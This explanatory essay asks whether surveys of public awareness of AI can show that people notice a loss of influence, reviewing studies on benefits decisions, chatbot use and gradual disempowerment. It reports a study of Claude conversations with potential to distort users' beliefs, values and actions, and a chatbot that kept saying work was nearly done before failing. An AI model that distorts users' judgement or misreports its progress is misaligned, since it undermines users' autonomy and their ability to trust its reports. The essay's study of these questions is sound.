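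People may find it especially hard to notice a change in who or what is making decisions. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people interacted with virtual characters. The researchers told participants whether a computer or a human controlled each character, but not that control could switch partway through. Participants later watched recordings and moved a slider to show who they thought was in control at each moment. Their judgements stayed close to what they had first been told, with no evidence that they shifted when control did. However, how much participants liked the characters seemed to depend on how much of the interaction a human had controlled.

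So these participants apparently responded to the change without recognising it. The experiment was small, and an encounter in virtual reality is very different from a benefit claim. Still, a claimant who learned years ago that an officer decides her case may keep believing this long after the officer starts following a score.

### What the 18% figure can show

The main argument for using awareness as a proxy is that people cannot knowingly trace a loss of influence to AI unless they know AI is involved, so awareness limits how many can do so correctly. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, 18% of UK adults had heard of using AI to assess benefit eligibility. If such a tool reduced every claimant's influence, and claimants were as aware of this use as adults overall, at most 18% of them could correctly trace the loss to AI from what they already knew.

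The true ceiling would be lower if some people said they had heard of the practice when they hadn't, and higher if a refusal prompted people to find out how the office had decided. Some people would also blame AI correctly by luck, since many who don't know of a particular tool still suspect that public services use AI.

The other 82% may still notice the loss. A claimant who has never heard of the tool can see that nobody listens to her any more, and can blame the officer, the government or her own poor explanation. Low awareness rules out widespread, informed blame of AI, but it doesn't show that people notice nothing.

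High awareness is much less informative, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *A* be the share of people who know that AI is present and *L* the share who notice a loss. The share who do both must lie between two limits:

max(0, *A* + *L* − 1) ≤ share who do both ≤ min(*A*, *L*)

Suppose 40% of people notice a loss of influence. If 18% know about the AI, between 0% and 18% both know about it and notice a loss. If 93% know, as with driverless cars, between 33% and 40% do both. In the second case, the share who do both depends almost entirely on how many people notice a loss, which an awareness survey doesn't measure.

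Awareness questions also have a practical advantage because Pew and the Ada Lovelace Institute have already asked some of them more than once. A new question about lost influence would have no earlier results for comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in armed forces may shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded authority, and suggests that longitudinal studies or methods like time series forecasting might reveal the process earlier. The existing awareness series are short, though, and a change of method can make results from different years hard to compare, as probably happened with the Ada Lovelace figures for loans.

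### Awareness without any loss

A proxy should change when the thing it stands for changes, but awareness often changes for other reasons. A television documentary about algorithms in the benefits system could double awareness in a month without changing how benefits offices make decisions. An office could also give its algorithm much more weight without any publicity, and claimants would lose influence while awareness stayed the same.

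Awareness by itself may produce a feeling of lost control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this on 1,198 people from an online panel in the UK. Each person read randomly assigned versions of three short descriptions of government work, one each on tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some versions, human officials did the work. In others, AI helped, with advantages such as greater efficiency. Some of the AI versions also warned that the government could become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that its reasoning was opaque.

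After each description, respondents rated two statements about control, neither of which mentioned AI. One was "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government". On a scale from 1 to 7, the average sense of lost control was 4.14 after a description of human officials. It was 0.36 points higher after the favourable description of AI, and 5.43 after the version that warned of dependence. Respondents' actual influence did not change during the few minutes the survey took, and at the end the researchers reminded them that the descriptions were hypothetical.

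Someone who reads that AI may soon help run the tax system could sensibly conclude that citizens will have less control over it, so the respondents weren't necessarily being irrational. But the result makes it harder to validate awareness as a proxy. The obvious test is whether people who know more about AI in government also feel less in control. Wuttke and colleagues show that this correlation could appear without any loss of influence, because learning about the AI had changed how people felt.

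The favourable description also raised trust in government, from 3.21 to 3.71 on the same scale. People can therefore welcome a use of AI while feeling that it reduces their control. On Pew's quiz, by contrast, people who recognised more everyday uses were less worried about AI. The two studies differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that people stay in charge when they use fitness trackers and playlists, but not when a tax office uses AI. If so, a general awareness score that combined both kinds of use would be hard to interpret.

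### People who know about the AI and like it

Regular chatbot users already know that they are using AI, which is the first step toward noticing a loss of influence. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of them daily users, between April and July 2025. Participants kept a video diary and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices, and 12 of them spoke to the researchers again later. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

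Most participants felt that using AI had made them more capable. They said it helped them get tasks done, think clearly, manage emotions and deal with other people. Errors did little to change this. One business owner relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, after several messages saying the work was nearly done. She kept using it because she credited it with much larger improvements in her life. Others worried about losing abilities they valued. A man who caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum feared he was "getting dumb", but like most who shared this worry, he did not plan to use AI less.

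Participants reported fewer gains in their ability to deal with complex systems and institutions. They generally did not feel that AI helped them influence the labour market, the government or technology, and some felt their influence had not changed or had shrunk. One German participant described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effects on society. A participant could answer in a survey that AI has given her more control over her life and still think she has no influence over where society is heading.

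The sample was small and Beacock and colleagues chose people who were ahead of most others in adopting AI, so the study can't show how common this combination is. The researchers also didn't measure whether participants had become more capable. They did interview a friend or relative alongside four participants in each location, to find out where the participant's account differed from what others had seen. Surveys of perceived influence could use the same check, since a person who has stopped making her own decisions may notice this later than the people around her do.

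### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that people let AI displace their judgement. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

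The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her own values. A single conversation rarely reveals what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a moral question counts as mild, and systematically leaving moral judgements to Claude counts as severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

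The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential to distort beliefs is rare, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would appear in about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and appeared in less than 1% of those about software development.

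These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, where two raters choosing at random would come that close about 63% of the time. Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of its severe ratings.

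The study's results on user ratings matter more to the question of noticing than the rates do. The study applied the same method to over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and the same was true for values and actions. These users knew they were talking to AI and had often asked it to decide for them, with questions like "what should I do". Knowing that AI was involved evidently didn't lead most of them to object.

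But a thumbs up doesn't prove that someone failed to notice a loss of influence. People can knowingly leave a decision to Claude and be glad they did, as they might with a trusted doctor, and Sharma and colleagues accept that their finding may reflect a genuine wish to defer. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. As Anthropic points out, people who leave feedback may differ from other users, and they are more likely to leave it when a conversation is unusually good or bad.

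The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and in the main sample they found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations more favourably than average, and most expressed continued belief. That makes sense, since a person who recognised the belief as false would no longer hold it.

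Users who had acted on Claude's words were less happy. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings of conversations with signs of distorted actions were well below average. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify these conversations. But the summaries also describe messages that led to rejection, arguments and blocked accounts. These users had known about the AI all along, and another person's reaction probably showed some of them what they had given up. A benefit claimant may get no such signal, because she never sees what would have happened if an officer had listened to her.

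Anthropic has an interest in low rates, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. But Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating criteria, so other AI companies could repeat the analysis on their own products. Their study concerns individual judgement rather than power in society, and they note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of distortion they measured.

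### Losses with no decision to point to

All the examples so far involve a decision about one person, but the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is largely about influence that people hold together. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a government might protect people from job losses by paying them out of the wealth that AI produces. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them, which would give the government leverage over its voters. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI could help write laws too complex for citizens to understand without AI assistance.

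Someone living under such a government might receive a generous payment on time every month. She would have no refusal to appeal and could get no notice that AI had made a decision about her. She could know exactly which software calculated the payment and still see no sign of the loss of influence.

Voting raises a similar difficulty. One voter in a constituency of 50,000 has almost no chance of deciding the result. If elections came to determine half as much as they do now, her tiny influence would halve. She couldn't detect that from experience, even though the electorate as a whole would have lost a great deal. To notice the loss, people would have to look at what governments do after elections, not at how anyone has treated them personally.

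Collective losses of influence therefore weaken the argument that awareness sets a ceiling on noticing. That argument depends on there being a particular tool in a particular place that people either know about or don't. When influence declines across many institutions at once, it is unclear what a person would have to be aware of.

### How the alternatives compare

Questions about perceived say and political efficacy bear on the loss of influence, which awareness questions don't measure. They also cover people who have noticed something but blamed the wrong cause, so they could capture some of the 82%. But questions about the present level of influence don't reveal a fall unless pollsters repeat them, and efficacy questions omit the cause. Experience and expectations also affect the answers. Perceived say over a named use of AI, as in Pew's health care survey, is the closer match because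 it at least specifies the AI.

Appeal records show what people do rather than what they feel. If a benefits office starts using AI and appeals double, claimants have presumably noticed that something is wrong. A fall in appeals is harder to interpret, because decisions may have improved or claimants may have given up. Success rates are a closer measure of influence. If 40 of every 100 appeals used to succeed and now 20 do, claimants' arguments may count for less, or the office may be making fewer mistakes. The records show what claimants attribute the problem to only if the appeal form asks.

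The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that officials reject, measures officials' influence, not what claimants notice. It is also ambiguous. If officials reject 50 recommendations out of 1,000, they may be correcting every mistake in a good system or approving hundreds of mistakes in a bad one. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests testing for "rubber-stamping" by sending officials cases they ought to reject. If they approved 70 of 100 planted errors, a low override rate would not show that the AI made few mistakes. According to a reply to the post, such tests concentrate on the expected kinds of failure. They could miss an official who spots an error but does nothing because she fears being held liable.

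The indicators proposed by Kulveit and colleagues measure human influence more directly. Besides those mentioned at the start, they include how much AI systems spend without supervision, the role of AI in legal processes and policymaking, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. These indicators could show a collective loss of influence that no individual could detect, but not whether anyone has noticed it. Some also don't clearly distinguish useful AI from harmful AI. For example, the LessWrong post points out that programmers who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost any power that matters. The post suggests combining figures on AI use with interviews.

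A formal definition shows what any measure of loss has to establish. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a person who takes advice from an AI system and defines her disempowerment at time *t* as

*Dis*ₜ = *V*(alone) − E[*V*ₜ(with the adviser)]

A person's disempowerment is the value of what she could have attained with no adviser, minus the expected value of what she attains as she goes on acting with the adviser's messages. If she could have reached 60 alone and reaches 45 with the adviser, her disempowerment is 15. Both values use the goals she started with, so she can't reduce the figure just by coming to want less. A survey respondent sees only the 45. She would have to imagine the 60, and might have little idea of it if she had relied on the adviser for years.

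Few of these works consider awareness as a measure. Kulveit and colleagues do not include it among their proposed indicators, and the LessWrong post does not suggest it, though the post does say that people might count as more disempowered if they report it themselves. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence humans retain, but not of what people know. Sharma and colleagues want to raise awareness of the drawbacks of AI assistants, but as a way to help users give informed consent. Somebody may have proposed awareness surveys as a proxy for noticing a loss of influence elsewhere, but these works offer no argument for them, so anyone who wants to use awareness this way will have to test it.

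### A better design: interviews linked to records

Such a test could combine an organisation's records with repeated interviews of the same people. The best setting would be a benefits office about to introduce an AI tool in stages and willing to choose at random which claims the tool scores first. DWP's existing model for advance payments would be a poor choice because, if it scores every request, there is no group without AI for comparison.

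An independent pollster would interview 2,000 claimants before the office adopted the tool and again after their next decision. The tool would have scored half of the claims in that second round. The second interview would start with open questions about what had decided the outcome, to avoid suggesting AI. The pollster would then ask whether explaining their circumstances had made more or less difference than last time, and why. The final question would ask whether they thought the office had used AI.

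The office's records would show how often a claimant's explanation changed a decision. Suppose the rate used to be 30% and is now 15% for claims the tool scored, but still 30% for the others. Claimants whose claims were scored have then lost influence because of AI. The table gives hypothetical answers from the second interview.

| Answer | Tool scored the claim (1,000 people) | Tool did not score the claim (1,000 people) |
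|---|---|---|
| The office used AI on my claim | 240 | 150 |
| My explanation counted for less than last time | 400 | 250 |
| It counted for less, and AI was the reason | 80 | 30 |

For the presence of AI, the detection rate is 24% and the false-alarm rate is 15%. For a loss of influence due to AI, the rates are 8% and 3%. That 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. A survey that asked only about awareness would have reported 24%, which is well below the 40% who reported a loss of influence and three times the 8% who connected the loss to AI.

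The false-alarm rate also means that a general survey could be misleading. Suppose the office used AI on one claim in five. About 17% of all claimants would say it had used AI on theirs, 5% correctly and 12% incorrectly, so roughly seven in ten of those who said yes would be wrong.

To test awareness as a proxy for noticing a loss of influence, the pollster would ask claimants in the first interview whether they had heard of AI in benefit assessment. The pollster would later compare the share who reported a loss among those who had heard of it with the share among those who hadn't. In the invented figures below, 18% had heard of it.

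| Reported that their explanation counted for less | Tool scored the claim | Tool did not score the claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI in benefit assessment | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| Had not heard of it | 37% | 22% | 15 points |

In this example, people who had heard of AI in benefits were 18 points more likely to report a loss, both when the tool had scored their claims and when there had been no loss. The tool raised reports by 15 points among aware and unaware people alike, so awareness made people readier to report a loss but no better at detecting one. A researcher who looked only at people whose claims were scored might mistakenly conclude that awareness helps people to notice. If the tool had raised reports by 30 points among aware people and 12 among the rest, awareness would have been a useful sign that someone could detect a loss.

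With only about 180 aware claimants in each half of the sample, the margin of error on the 15-point difference between the two groups would be about 10 points. In a real study, the pollster would have to recruit several thousand claimants or seek out more who had heard of the practice. People might also learn about AI in benefits from the first interview. To measure that effect, the pollster could interview some claimants only after their second decision and compare their answers with everyone else's.
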